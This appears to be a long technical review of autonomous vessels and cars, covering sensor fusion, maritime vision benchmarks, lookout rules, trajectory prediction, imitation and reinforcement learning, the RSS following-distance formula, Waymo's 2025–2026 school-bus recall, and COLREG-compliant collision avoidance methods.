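*Context-Aware Sensor Modeling for Asynchronous Multi-Sensor Tracking in Stone Soup* (Larsen and Mathiassen, 2026) shows how combining sensors can make tracking worse. The recordings came from an unmanned Norwegian vessel whose radar covered distances from 50 to 1,612 m, apart from a 65-degree blind sector astern. Its lidar was reliable only up to 50 m and detected nothing beyond 80 m. The radar updated 0.8 times a second and the lidar ten times, so the tracker processed about 12 lidar scans between two radar updates.

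In the simplest version, the tracker assumed that each sensor had a 40% chance of detecting any target, wherever it was. Every lidar scan that missed a boat 500 m away therefore counted as evidence that the boat did not exist. Each miss multiplied the weight of the boat's track by 0.6 (1 − 0.4), so after 12 misses the weight was 0.2% of its original value. The tracker lost boats that the radar was detecting normally.

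Radar alone scored 74.3 out of 100 for tracking, but radar and lidar together scored only 42.0. Larsen and Mathiassen then made the detection probability depend on each sensor's coverage. The lidar's probability became zero beyond 80 m, so the system no longer treated a lidar miss there as evidence that no boat was present. With this change and a similar correction for false echoes, the combined system scored 81.4. They tested only two sequences with a few boats, but the same error could occur with a camera in fog if the software treats an empty image as evidence of an empty sea.

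### Why learned vision is difficult at sea

Distant objects cover very few pixels. In one set of thermal images, 63.4% of the labelled objects were smaller than 32 by 32 pixels, and the median navigational object, such as a buoy, measured about 8 by 19 pixels (Kiefer, Augustin and colleagues, 2026, *4th Workshop on Maritime Computer Vision (MaCVi)*).

The camera also moves with the ship. Jokela and Kauvo recommend a resolution of at least 70 pixels per degree. At that resolution, one degree of pitch shifts the horizon by 70 pixels, several times the height of that median object. The software has to correct for this motion before it can match detections from one frame to the next. *Decentralized Multi-Robot Obstacle Detection and Tracking in a Maritime Scenario* (2026) lists reflections, haze, glare and wakes as further difficulties. Spray can block the view altogether, and *USVTrack* (2025)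 includes a scene in which radar detects a boat that water droplets hide from the camera.

Labelled images are scarce too. The thermal contest provided only 704 for training, few enough that labelling errors matter. One team corrected inconsistent labels on wind turbines, which helped more than any other single technique reported in the contest. Larger collections are appearing, such as *WUTDet* (2026), a "100K-scale" dataset for ship detection.

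The best results from the main contests of spring 2026, shown in the table, give an idea of current performance. They include results from reference models that did not compete.

| Benchmark | Task | Training / validation / test images | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaRS | Outline and classify everything in view of a small vessel | 2,605 / 198 / 1,203 | Panoptic quality of 57.3 out of 100 |
| LaRS, embedded version | Separate water, sky and obstacles on a small onboard computer, at 30 frames per second or more | Same dataset | 68% of obstacles found; 66% of detections correct |
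| Maritime Collision Avoidance Dataset | Detect vessels and navigational objects in thermal images | 704 / 173 / 381 | Average precision of 0.49, or 0.83 if an IoU of 0.5 is enough |
| Vision-to-Chart | Find buoys and match them to a chart | 4,285 / 904 / 924 | 69% of buoys found; 92% of detections correct |

Panoptic quality adds up the IoU of all correctly matched objects, then divides by the number of matches plus half the misses and half the false alarms. If a model finds 60 of 100 boats with an average IoU of 0.8 and raises 20 false alarms, it scores (60 × 0.8)/(60 + 20 + 10), or 53 out of 100. The best model on LaRS, *PanSR* (2024), scores 95.4 for water, sky and fixed obstacles but 43.0 for boats, buoys, swimmers and other moving or floating obstacles. Detection rates are lowest for the smallest objects, which are also the most common.

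The thermal result is weak evidence of what a ship could use in real time, because the winning system needed two to three minutes per image on a powerful graphics processor. A simpler detector that ran at 32 frames per second had an average precision of 0.31. In the embedded contest, no 2026 entry beat the previous year's winner, whose results appear in the table.

Night remains a serious problem, even with thermal cameras and lidar. In another contest, on the MULTIAQUA dataset, the winning model's IoU for moving obstacles fell from 79% by day to 35% at night, and the runner-up's fell from 70% to 7%.

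### Two field studies of camera lookouts

In 2018, Blanke and colleagues had navigators on Danish ferries wear eye-tracking glasses in daylight. They later ran a detector on images from cameras on the same ships. On average, the detector classified an object 24 seconds before the navigator's eyes first settled on it. The lead was 30 seconds for ships and 11 for buoys.

The differences varied widely, with a standard deviation of 41 seconds. If they followed the normal curve the researchers fitted, the navigator was first in about 28% of cases. The comparison leaves out every object that either the detector or the navigator missed, because it needs a time for both. The navigators also had other work to do and may have ignored some objects because they posed no danger.

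In a separate test on 111 images, the detector found all 130 nearby ships and buoys, but only about 33% of distant buoys and 66% of distant ships. (The figure for distant ships is uncertain, because the study's table of counts lists no missed ships.) The detector also reported 40 objects that did not exist, often because it mistook clouds or distant land for ships.

Jokela and Kauvo tested cameras at the Harmaja pilot station in Finland in February and March 2023, and used only clear-weather images to assess detection. A detector trained on ships found one large ferry at about 19 km and another at 20 km, each in a box of 7 by 11 or 12 pixels. They conclude that in clear weather, with winds of up to 5.5 m/s, current cameras can achieve the detection distances required of a lookout.

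This conclusion goes further than the evidence. The two ferries are selected examples and don't provide a detection rate, and the cameras stood on land, where they did not pitch. The required distances, which Jokela and Kauvo took mainly from the radar standard, also cover much smaller targets than a ferry. At their minimum resolution of 70 pixels per degree, such targets would be tiny:

| Target | Height | Required distance | Height in the image |
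|---|---|---|---|
| Ship over 5,000 gross tonnage | 10 m | 20.4 km | 2.0 pixels |
| Small vessel with radar reflector | 4 m | 9.3 km | 1.7 pixels |
| 10 m boat without reflector | 2 m | 6.3 km | 1.3 pixels |
| Channel marker (optional requirement) | 1 m | 3.7 km | 1.1 pixels |

A zoom lens enlarges the target but narrows the view. Covering the required 120 degrees ahead takes an image 8,400 pixels across, even at the minimum resolution.

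### Whether sensors can keep a proper lookout

Rule 5 of the COLREG requires every vessel to keep a proper lookout at all times, "by sight and hearing as well as by all available means appropriate". The lookout must allow a full appraisal of the situation and the risk of collision. The STCW, the international convention on seafarers' training and watchkeeping, adds the duty to detect shipwrecked people, wrecks and debris.

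The case for treating sensors as equivalent to a human lookout rests partly on human weaknesses. A camera system doesn't get tired and can cover every direction at once. IMO guidance already lets the officer of the watch serve as the only lookout in daylight, after a careful assessment of weather, traffic and nearby hazards. ABB, which develops electronic lookouts, points out that human performance is only vaguely defined and varies with alertness, health and time of day. Kalevi Tervo, an ABB engineer quoted by MarineLink, argues that people and automation differ so much that "equivalent or better" loses its meaning for a single function such as lookout. His criticism is fair, but without a measured human baseline, nobody can show that a camera system passes the "equivalent or better" test.

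The main technical objection is that the different sensors tend to miss the same objects. Small boats, debris and people in the water often don't show up on radar or AIS, and learned vision also performs worst on small objects. Jokela and Kauvo would require the system to detect each object 80% of the time, a figure adapted from the radar standard's eight scans out of ten. But a system could reach 80% overall and still never detect a kayak in glare, if all the missed frames were of that kayak. Hearing is another gap, since neither field study tested sound signals.

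Appraisal also involves anticipation. Blanke and colleagues describe a navigator on the ferry from Elsinore to Helsingborg who watches the headland at Kronborg Castle because large, fast ships may appear from behind it. A detector detects only what is already in the image, so anticipating such ships would require other software.

The law on lookout is also unsettled. *A Study of the Application Barriers to the Use of Autonomous Ships*, which draws on the opinions of four nautical scientists and two deck officers, concludes that Rule 5 needs to be amended to permit lookout by computer vision alone. Cameras that assist a human lookout don't require an amendment, and Jokela and Kauvo suggest starting with those. They propose installing them first on a cruise ship, where the bridge can be so wide that the officer has to walk across it to see everything.

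## Predicting other road users and choosing what to do

A driverless car can detect everything around it correctly and still drive badly, because the right action depends on what other road users do next.

### Forecasting several futures

A typical prediction model takes in about one second of each road user's past motion, along with the nearby lanes, crossings and traffic lights, and forecasts the next eight seconds. The network converts each road user's past motion and each stretch of lane into a list of numbers. It then computes how strongly each should influence the others, so that a parked van can change the forecast for the cyclist behind it. For each road user, it outputs perhaps six possible paths, each with a probability.

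Predicting a single path would often be wrong. If half the cars at a fork go left and half go right, the path with the smallest average squared error runs down the middle, where nobody drives. Developers avoid this by comparing all six predicted paths with the one the driver took, then correcting only the closest and raising its probability. Common benchmark scores also count only the closest path, so a model can do well on them even if it gave that path a probability of 1%.

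Forecasting each road user separately causes another error. Suppose two cars reach a narrow gap together, and each goes first half the time. Multiplying the separate forecasts gives a 25% chance that both go, although one driver nearly always yields. Joint models avoid this by forecasting combinations, such as "the first car goes and the second waits". Ullrich and colleagues also mention occupancy flow, an emerging approach that forecasts how the occupied parts of the map will move.

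### Scoring the car's own options

The planner combines these forecasts with the paths the car could take. Suppose a pedestrian is standing beside a parked van. If they step out, the car has a 40% chance of hitting them at its present speed and a 2% chance if it slows down. The planner gives each option a score, where lower is better, by multiplying the probability of a collision by 1,000 and adding a penalty for delay. In this example, the penalty is 2 for slowing and 10 for stopping.

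| Option | Cost if the pedestrian has a 5% chance of stepping out | Cost if the chance is 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Keep speed | 20 | 2 |
| Slow down | 3 | 2.1 |
| Stop and wait | 10 | 10 |

The car slows down in the first case and, by a narrow margin, keeps its speed in the second. The decision therefore depends on a small probability, whose accuracy is hard to check because few recordings show anyone stepping out. It also depends on the weight of 1,000; if engineers doubled it, the car would slow down in both cases. Real planners use many more terms and keep recalculating them, so the car can still react if the pedestrian moves.

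### Imitation and compounding errors

Developers can train a model to copy human drivers instead of choosing all the weights by hand. This is called imitation learning. In its simplest form, behaviour cloning, the model receives recorded situations and learns to output what the driver did in each.

Imitation learning is difficult because the model's own actions determine which situations it meets next. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) analyses this problem. Suppose a drive has T steps, each with a penalty between 0 and 1, and the model makes a mistake with probability ε at each step, measured in situations the human expert encountered. One mistake may put the car half a metre too close to the kerb, where the expert never was. The measured error rate no longer applies there, and in the worst case the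 model gets every remaining step wrong. A mistake at step t can therefore affect T − t further steps. Summing ε(T − t) over the whole drive gives about εT²/2, so the extra penalty can grow as εT².

Their remedy, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), is to let the model drive and ask the expert what they would have done in each situation it reaches. Developers add these answers to the training data, retrain the model and repeat. Because the model has now been trained to recover from its own mistakes, the number of extra mistakes can grow only as εT. With ten decisions a second and an ε of 0.0001, the worst-case estimate falls from 18 to 0.06 for a one-minute drive and from 72 to 0.12 for a two-minute drive.

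This improvement is not guaranteed, because ε in the second case is the error rate on situations the model itself gets into, which may be higher. The improvement also depends on the model being able to recover easily from a single mistake, which is true of a slight drift in the lane but not of pulling out in front of a lorry. Training this way on a public road is dangerous, because it means letting a half-trained model drive so that it can make mistakes.

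Developers therefore often create the mistakes artificially. In Waymo's work on *ChauffeurNet*, Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) found that even 30 million recorded examples, about 60 days of continuous driving, were not enough for plain imitation. They shifted the car sideways in some of the recordings and trained the model to return to its lane. They also added penalties for collisions and for leaving the road.

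A model trained to imitate human drivers can learn to respond to something that accompanies the driver's action but did not cause it. This error is called causal confusion, and more data does not necessarily fix it. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A model whose input includes the light may learn to brake whenever it is on. Its predictions on recordings are accurate because the human driver has already pressed the pedal and turned on the light. When the model drives, the light stays off and the car doesn't brake for a pedestrian.

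The car's own speed can mislead a model in the same way. In recordings, a stationary car is usually still stationary a tenth of a second later, so the model may learn to stay stopped even when the light turns green. Removing speed from the model's inputs can help, although the planner may need it for other reasons. Developers need a closed-loop test, in which the system's actions change what it sees next, because a test on recordings won't reveal the fault.

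### Reinforcement learning in simulation

Reinforcement learning doesn't need a human example for each situation. The model tries actions in a simulator and receives a numerical reward, which might increase with progress and decrease with collisions and harsh braking. Training makes actions that led to higher rewards more likely. The model can crash millions of times without hurting anyone, and it learns from situations its own mistakes created.

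In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues (2025) trained a model on 1.6 billion km of simulated driving among copies of itself, without any recordings of human drivers. It beat earlier systems on three benchmarks and averaged 17.5 years of continuous driving between incidents in the researchers' own simulator. This is strong evidence that self-play can teach a model to negotiate with other traffic. However, the model received the positions of nearby road users directly, so the results don't account for perception errors, and real drivers may behave differently from the simulated ones.

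A reward can also omit something that matters. If it penalises collisions but not frightening people, a car may learn to pass pedestrians with a few centimetres to spare. Many developers therefore start with imitation, which gives the model ordinary human habits, and then use reinforcement learning to improve it in dangerous situations that the recordings rarely contain.

### End-to-end systems in 2025 and 2026

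An end-to-end network can learn by either method, and recent designs add two kinds of model. One is a world model, which forecasts how a scene will develop after a given action, often by generating future camera images. A planner can use it to compare actions, and developers can use it to produce scenes for training and testing. In February 2026 Waymo presented a world model that generates matching camera and lidar data, including for situations its cars have rarely encountered.

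A vision-language-action model starts from a network trained on images and text, which is then trained to output a driving path as well. Its general knowledge is meant to help in rare cases. For example, a model trained on text about school buses may need fewer driving examples to learn why children might be nearby. Nvidia's Alpamayo-R1, presented in 2025, generates a short explanation of the causes behind a decision and then outputs a path. Its developers reported up to 12% better planning accuracy in difficult cases than with a version that output only the path. They also reported a response time of 99 milliseconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 1.4 m. The explanation does not prove how the network reached its decision, because the text and the path can disagree.

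*Bench2Drive* (Jia and colleagues, 2024) compares such systems in closed loop. It uses 220 short routes in the CARLA driving simulator, covering 44 kinds of situation, such as a cut-in or a pedestrian emerging from behind a parked car. The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty factor for each infraction. A car that finishes the route but hits another vehicle scores 60. The success rate counts only the routes completed in time and without an infraction.

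UniAD, an influential end-to-end network from 2023, had a driving score of 46 and succeeded on 16% of routes. In 2025, the vision-language-action models ORION and SimLingo reached scores of 78 and 85, with success rates of 55% and 67%. SimLingo still failed on about one route in three, though the benchmark's routes are short and each includes a difficult event.

Late in 2025, TransFuser v6 reached a driving score of 95 without a language model. *LEAD* (Nguyen et al., 2025) attributes much of the gain to a change in the teacher, or "expert", which is usually a program with access to the position of every object in the simulation, including those behind a wall. A student with only cameras and other sensors can't learn why the expert brakes for a hidden pedestrian, and this can lead to causal confusion. Nguyen and colleagues restricted the expert to information closer to what the student could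 see. Their result suggests that better training data can matter as much as a larger or more fashionable model.

### A fixed rule for following distance

A developer can also place a fixed rule around a learned planner, and reject any path that breaks it. The best-known set of such rules is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) of the driver-assistance company Mobileye proposed in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. For a car following another in the same direction, the minimum safe distance is

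d = vᵣρ + ½aρ² + (vᵣ + aρ)² / 2b − v_f² / 2B.

Here vᵣ is the speed of the rear car and v_f that of the front car. The rear car has a response time of ρ, during which it may accelerate at up to a. It then brakes at b or harder, while the front car brakes at no more than B. The first three terms are the distance the rear car covers before it stops, and the last is the distance the front car covers. If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero.

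Suppose two cars are travelling at 25 m/s (90 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 3 m/s², b = 4 m/s² and B = 8 m/s². The rear car travels 12.5 + 0.4 + 87.8 m before stopping and the front car 39.1 m, so the gap must be about 62 m, or 2.5 seconds of driving. If the rear car can count on braking at 7 m/s², the required gap shrinks to 24 m. The formula is exact, but the result depends heavily on values that somebody has to choose. Cautious values give a gap long enough that other drivers will keep moving into it, but less cautious ones may make the gap too short on a wet road.

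RSS also assumes that perception is correct. If the software overestimates the front car's speed by 2 m/s, it will accept a gap of 55 m, which is 6.5 m too short. If it fails to detect the car ahead, it has no distance to check. The rule also assumes that the front car cannot stop faster than B allows, which is false if that car runs into a stationary lorry. RSS has further rules for side-by-side driving, right of way and hidden road users, and all of them rest on assumptions about what other people might reasonably do. RSS is meant to ensure that a car following the rules will not cause a crash, provided the assumptions hold, but someone else can still crash into it.

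### The school-bus case

Some traffic rules look much simpler than this. Passing a school bus that is loading or unloading children is illegal in all 50 US states, according to The Verge's *Why Waymo is having a hard time stopping for school buses* (2026). The bus flashes red lights and extends a stop sign, and drivers must stop and wait until the signals end, which Waymo's cars repeatedly failed to do.

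The first case to attract wide attention happened in Atlanta on 22 September 2025. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes how a Waymo car with no safety operator approached the right side of a stopped bus from a side street. The car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, close to children who were getting off, and continued down the road past the extended stop arm. According to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*, Waymo said that the bus was blocking a driveway the car was leaving, that the lights and stop sign were not visible from there, and that the car kept a safe distance from the children. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October. Because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, the regulator thought similar incidents had very likely already happened.

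Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the fault to an interaction between prediction and planning. The software already had features to keep the car from blocking priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. A release dated 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. With the new predictions, the software could classify a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle and make it drive on to clear the path, overriding the rule to wait that protected children.

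On 30 October Waymo decided to release a correction ahead of its normal schedule. The new software no longer prioritized avoiding an obstruction over staying stopped for a school bus. The rollout began on 5 November, and the same day Waymo wrote to the Austin Independent School District in Texas about its software updates. On 20 November the district replied in *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025) that it had counted 19 violations since the start of the school year, five of them after Waymo's letter. In one, a car drove past the bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. The district demanded that Waymo stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m.

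These five violations are limited evidence that the correction failed, because the cars involved may still have had the old software. The last of the 19 violations occurred on 14 November, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*, and the rollout finished on 17 November. An incident on 1 December is harder to explain this way. According to a complaint quoted in Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school*, a Waymo car passed a bus that had been stopped with its red lights flashing for nearly a minute.

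On 5 December, Waymo announced a voluntary recall over software that let its cars illegally pass school buses, and it filed the recall on the 10th. All 3,067 vehicles covered already had the correction. The company reported 12 related citations and no collisions. It refused to suspend service around schools because it believed the correction was sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

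That month, the Austin district lent Waymo seven buses from different manufacturers and a parking lot for four hours of tests with two cars. In *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026), the district's transport director says "another two or three violations" followed. By mid-January, the district's total was 24 violations.

One of these later incidents had a different cause. The NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes a Waymo car in Austin that stopped correctly for a bus on the other side of the road on 12 January 2026. The car then sent a remote assistance agent the question: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus. Changing which of two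 driving rules took priority could not have prevented the Waymo car's error, because the car acted on a wrong answer about whether the school-bus rule applied. Waymo and the district have also collected data on different patterns of bus lights, which suggests that recognising the signals was part of the problem.

Philip Koopman, a researcher in autonomous vehicle safety, doubts that Waymo's recall explanation covers even the earlier cases. The recall describes cars that stopped or were stopping and then drove on, but he points out in *The Waymo School Bus Problem* that in many of the videos the car did not visibly stop or slow down. He and the robotics professor Missy Cummings suspect a shift towards end-to-end learning, which can make a specific error hard to correct. Waymo says it combines modular and end-to-end methods. In its recall report, it attributes the problem to a change in prediction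 but does not disclose the new model's design, so the suspicion remains a guess.

Koopman also argues that Waymo should have put loading school buses outside its ODD until it could handle them, for example by avoiding bus routes at school times. This argument is strong because the district had offered precise hours and Waymo controls where its cars go. His comparison with human drivers is weaker because it doesn't account for mileage. He counts 24 violations for about 200 Waymo cars in Austin, or 12 per 100 cars, against roughly one per 100 for human drivers. Based on NHTSA's and Waymo's figures, a Waymo car drives some 34,000 to 52,000 miles a year, perhaps three to five times as far as a typical private car. Waymo's violation rate per mile would therefore be about two to four times the human rate, which would still be poor for a company that was aiming to outperform human drivers around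 school buses.

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA closed its first investigation and opened recall query RQ26006, which covers 2,895 Waymo vehicles. NHTSA's opening document, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), refers to "a large number of reported incidents", "a majority" of them after 17 November 2025, when Waymo had finished installing the remedy. NHTSA will assess whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents. The query could lead NHTSA to seek a new or wider recall, but opening it is not a finding that the remedy failed.

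NHTSA has kept the total confidential, which makes "a majority" hard to interpret. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months before the correction was complete, and the period afterwards was much longer. Most incidents could therefore fall in the later period even if they had become less frequent.

Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" around school buses and had "received no citations since March". That is encouraging, but schools close for the summer, and a citation usually requires a camera on the bus or a police officer nearby. Austin has cameras on all 519 of its buses, but many other districts have none. A better measure would be the share of encounters with stopped school buses in which a Waymo car broke the law. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (December 2025), NHTSA asked Waymo for the number of such encounters for every vehicle, and for the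 planned paths and predicted trajectories in each incident.

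## Avoiding collisions at sea and controlling a ship

Ships have less need than cars to predict what others will do, because the international collision regulations (COLREGs) usually require one of two approaching ships to keep out of the way and the other to hold its course. A collision-avoidance program must follow these rules too, since nearly every ship it meets has a human officer who expects it to. Avoiding a single ship takes only simple arithmetic, but expressing the rules as numbers is harder. A large hull also responds slowly to the program's commands.

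### What the rules require and what they leave open

The *Steering and Sailing Rules*, the part of the COLREG that governs manoeuvres, cover four situations that matter most to a program for engine-driven ships:

| Situation | Who keeps clear | How |
|---|---|---|
| Overtaking (Rule 13): one ship comes up from more than 22.5° behind the other's beam, the line straight out from its side | The overtaking ship | On either side, until it is well past |
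| Head-on (Rule 14): opposite or nearly opposite courses | Both | Each turns to starboard (right), so that they pass port side to port side |
| Crossing (Rule 15) | The ship that has the other on its starboard side | If possible, without crossing ahead of the other |
| Restricted visibility (Rule 19): the ships cannot see each other | Both | At a safe speed, acting early on radar information and avoiding a turn to port for a ship ahead, unless overtaking it |

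In a crossing or an overtaking, the ship that must keep clear is the give-way ship and the other is the stand-on ship. Under Rule 17, the stand-on ship must first keep its course and speed. It may act alone as soon as it becomes apparent that the give-way ship is not complying with the rules, and it must act once the two are so close that the give-way ship cannot prevent a collision by itself. If the stand-on ship acts early in a crossing, it should not turn to port for a ship on its port side, because the give-way ship will probably turn to starboard and the two would converge.

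When fog hides two ships from each other, neither is the stand-on ship, so a program has to determine whether another vessel is "in sight". Under the rules, a vessel is in sight only if it can be observed visually, but they do not specify whether detection by a thermal camera counts.

The program also has to identify the type of vessel it meets. The section of the COLREG beginning with Rule 11 sets an order of priority, in which an ordinary engine-driven ship keeps clear of a vessel that is fishing, sailing, restricted in its ability to manoeuvre or unable to manoeuvre at all. Officers recognise most of these vessels from the lights and shapes they display. A trawler with its nets out may look like any other small ship on radar, and a program that fails to detect its lights or shapes may wrongly predict that it will give way.

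Even if a system's perception were perfect, its developer would have to supply numbers that the rules leave out. Rule 8 requires avoiding action to be "positive, made in ample time" and consistent with good seamanship, roughly what a competent mariner would do, including precautions that no rule mentions. *Spatial-temporal recurrent reinforcement learning for autonomous ships* (2022) points out that the 41 rules contain no measurable quantities for deciding whether a manoeuvre complied. A passing distance of one nautical mile (1.85 km) may be reasonable in open water, but a harbour ferry might be unable to operate if it had to keep that distance.

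Some researchers use fuzzy logic, which replaces sharp thresholds with degrees. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025) describes a method that combines distance, relative speed and manoeuvring ability into advice such as "strongly avoid" or "slightly adjust". This makes the output easier for an officer to read, but someone still has to decide where one degree passes into the next. The same review cites an analysis of 513 collisions in which COLREG violations were the largest contributing factor. This finding supports using programs that follow the rules reliably, but it also means these programs will encounter ships that break them.

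### Calculating the closest approach

The closest point of approach (CPA) is the point at which two ships will be nearest to each other if both keep their course and speed. Let **r** be the other ship's position relative to one's own ship, and **v** its velocity relative to one's own. The time to the closest point and the distance there are

t = −(**r** · **v**) / |**v**|²

d = |**r** + **v**t|.

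If t is negative, the ships have already passed their closest point. If **v** is zero, the distance between them never changes.

Suppose a ship is heading north at 15 knots. Another ship, 3 nautical miles east and 3 north of it, is heading west at 15 knots. Then **r** = (3, 3) miles and **v** = (−15, −15) knots, so t = 90/450 = 0.2 hours, or 12 minutes, and d is zero, which means they will collide. An officer on the first ship could detect this without calculation, because the other ship stays exactly north-east as it gets closer. Under Rule 7, in Section I of the steering rules, ships must assume a risk of collision when the compass bearing of an approaching vessel does not appreciably change.

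The other ship is on the starboard side, so one's own ship must give way. The table compares some of its options, assuming that each change takes effect immediately.

| Action by one's own ship | Time to closest approach | Closest approach |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 min | Collision |
| Turn 10° to starboard now | 11 min | 0.4 miles, passing astern |
| Turn 30° to starboard now | 9.5 min | 1.1 miles, passing astern |
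| Turn 30° to starboard in 6 minutes | 10.7 min | 0.55 miles, passing astern |
| Slow to 10 knots now | 13.8 min | 0.8 miles, passing astern |
| Turn 30° to port now | 16.4 min | 1.1 miles, crossing ahead |

A turn to port gives exactly the same distance as a turn to starboard, so a program that considered only distance would rank them equally. But Rule 15 discourages crossing ahead, and the port turn is dangerous if the stand-on ship stops holding its course and turns 30° to starboard, as Rule 17 would lead it to do. The two ships would then be back on a collision course, whereas they would pass more than 2 miles apart if both had turned to starboard.

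The 10° turn can also look like ordinary wandering, and Rule 8 requires that a change of course should be large enough for the other vessel to notice. Each minute of delay reduces the passing distance from the 30° turn by about 170 m. With two minutes left, the same turn would leave only 340 m between the vessels, about the length of a very large ship.

At the starting distance, a 5° error in the other ship's estimated course shifts the predicted closest approach by almost 0.2 miles. Programs therefore need a margin for tracking errors in addition to the distance they are meant to keep.

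### How a ship responds to its rudder

The table above assumes that a ship can change course instantly. The usual simple correction is a steering model named after the Japanese engineer Kensaku Nomoto:

T(dr/dt) + r = Kδ.

Here δ is the rudder angle and r is the rate of turn. K is the rate of turn that each degree of rudder eventually produces, and T describes how slowly the turn builds up. After T seconds of constant rudder, a ship that was going straight has reached 63% of its final rate of turn. Engineers can estimate both numbers from a zigzag trial, in which the rudder goes to one side and then the other while instruments record the heading.

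A ship with K = 0.05 per second and T = 30 seconds eventually turns at half a degree per second with 10° of rudder. It takes 88 seconds to turn 30°, compared with 60 if it reached that rate at once. In the crossing example, the slow turn reduces the closest approach from 1.1 miles to about 1.0, even if the controller applies opposite rudder early enough to stop the turn at exactly 30°.

The Nomoto model works well for moderate rudder angles at a steady speed. It leaves out the speed a ship loses in a hard turn, and K and T change with speed and loading. A program tuned for a fully loaded ship may therefore be inaccurate for the same ship when it is empty.

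A current carries two ships in it equally, so it doesn't affect how close they pass to each other, but it does affect where they are relative to a shoal. To hold a straight track across a 2-knot current, a ship moving through the water at 15 knots has to point about 8° into the current. At 5 knots the angle is 24°. Wind pushes on the part of the ship above the water, with a force that grows with the square of the wind speed. It affects high-sided vessels such as car carriers most, particularly when they slow down, because the rudder's force shrinks roughly with the square of the speed of the water flowing past it.

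In shallow water, the seabed restricts the flow under the hull, so the ship usually turns in a wider circle. It also sinks deeper, an effect called squat. A common rule of thumb for open shallow water is that squat in metres equals C × V²/100, where V is the speed in knots and C is the ship's fullness, the share of a rectangular block that the underwater hull would fill. By this rule, a full-bodied tanker with a C of 0.8 sinks 1.8 m at 15 knots but 0.45 m at half that speed. An evasive turn that looks safe on the chart may put the ship aground if the program doesn't allow for speed.

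### Velocity obstacles

The first of three common ways to choose an evasive manoeuvre extends the closest-approach calculation. A velocity obstacle is the set of velocities that would bring one's own ship too close to another, assuming the other keeps its course and speed. Relative to the other ship, these velocities form a cone. In the crossing example, with a required distance of 1 mile, the cone reaches 13.6° to either side of the line between the ships. A 30° turn rotates the relative velocity by 15°, just enough to leave the cone, but a 25° turn would be too small.

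The program encodes the crossing rule by also forbidding velocities on the side of the cone that leads ahead of the other ship, which rules out the turn to port in the example. Other types of encounter need different forbidden regions, so the program has to classify the encounter first. If it misclassifies the encounter, it can forbid the wrong side.

The method guarantees the required distance if the other ship holds its course and one's own ship can reach the chosen velocity immediately. Real ships meet neither condition exactly. With several other ships, the cones may cover every velocity one's own ship can reach, and the method then has to choose the least bad one.

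*VORRT-COLREGs* (2021) combines velocity obstacles with a planner that searches for a longer route. In two-ship and multi-ship simulations, the method searched for paths that keep at least 200 m from other vessels. In the overtaking test, the ships came no closer than 1,365 m. That margin is reassuring for open water, but the result does not show how the planner would perform with only 200 m available.

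### Model predictive control

Model predictive control (MPC) accounts for the ship's slow response. The program simulates several possible manoeuvres over the next few minutes, using a steering model such as Nomoto's, and gives each a penalty for collision risk, delay and breaches of the rules. It carries out the first few seconds of the manoeuvre with the lowest penalty, then repeats the calculation with new sensor data. Developers can add the seabed and coastline as limits. *COLREGs Compliant Collision Avoidance and Grounding Prevention for Autonomous Marine Navigation* (2026) treats collision and grounding together, which matters because the turn to starboard that the rules call for may lead towards a shoal.

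How strictly the program follows a rule depends on whether the rule is a penalty or a hard limit in the calculation. If breaking the rule only adds a penalty, the program will break it whenever doing so reduces other penalties by more. This can be right, since the COLREG allow departures to avoid immediate danger, but it can also happen because somebody set the penalty too low. If the rule is a hard limit, the program will never select a manoeuvre that breaks it, but in heavy traffic there may be no permitted manoeuvre. In either case, any guarantee holds only for the simulated ship and the predicted traffic.

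*Hybrid Collision Avoidance for ASVs Compliant with COLREGs Rules 8 and 13-17* (2019) divides the work among three layers. The top layer plans an energy-saving route. The other two use model predictive control (MPC), the middle one to avoid traffic well in advance and the bottom one to handle emergencies at short range. Separate logic determines which rule applies to each vessel and stores the result, because a ship that starts out overtaking must keep clear even if it later appears to be crossing.

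The system avoided collisions in all three simulated scenarios, which included several vessels with different rules applying at once and some vessels that ignored the rules. Three scenarios give little evidence of how often the system would fail. Rule 17 is still especially hard to apply because the stand-on ship has to judge when the other ship can no longer avoid a collision alone. This depends on the other ship's turning ability, which the program usually has to guess.

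### Deep reinforcement learning

In deep reinforcement learning, as with cars, a neural network learns by steering a simulated ship through many encounters. Developers build the rules into the rewards, for example by penalising the network for passing on the wrong side. The trained network needs very little computing time, even with many vessels nearby, but the method does not guarantee that it will obey a rule in an encounter unlike those it trained on.

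Tests so far have given good results in simple situations. *Risk-based implementation of COLREGs for autonomous surface vehicles using deep reinforcement learning* (2021) reports 100 slightly varied simulations each of a head-on meeting, a crossing from starboard and a crossing from port. The network behaved correctly in all of them, but the paper warns that this may not carry over to more complex encounters. Even in these simple situations, a program that fails once in 100 times would have about a one-in-three chance of completing a set of 100 simulations without a failure.

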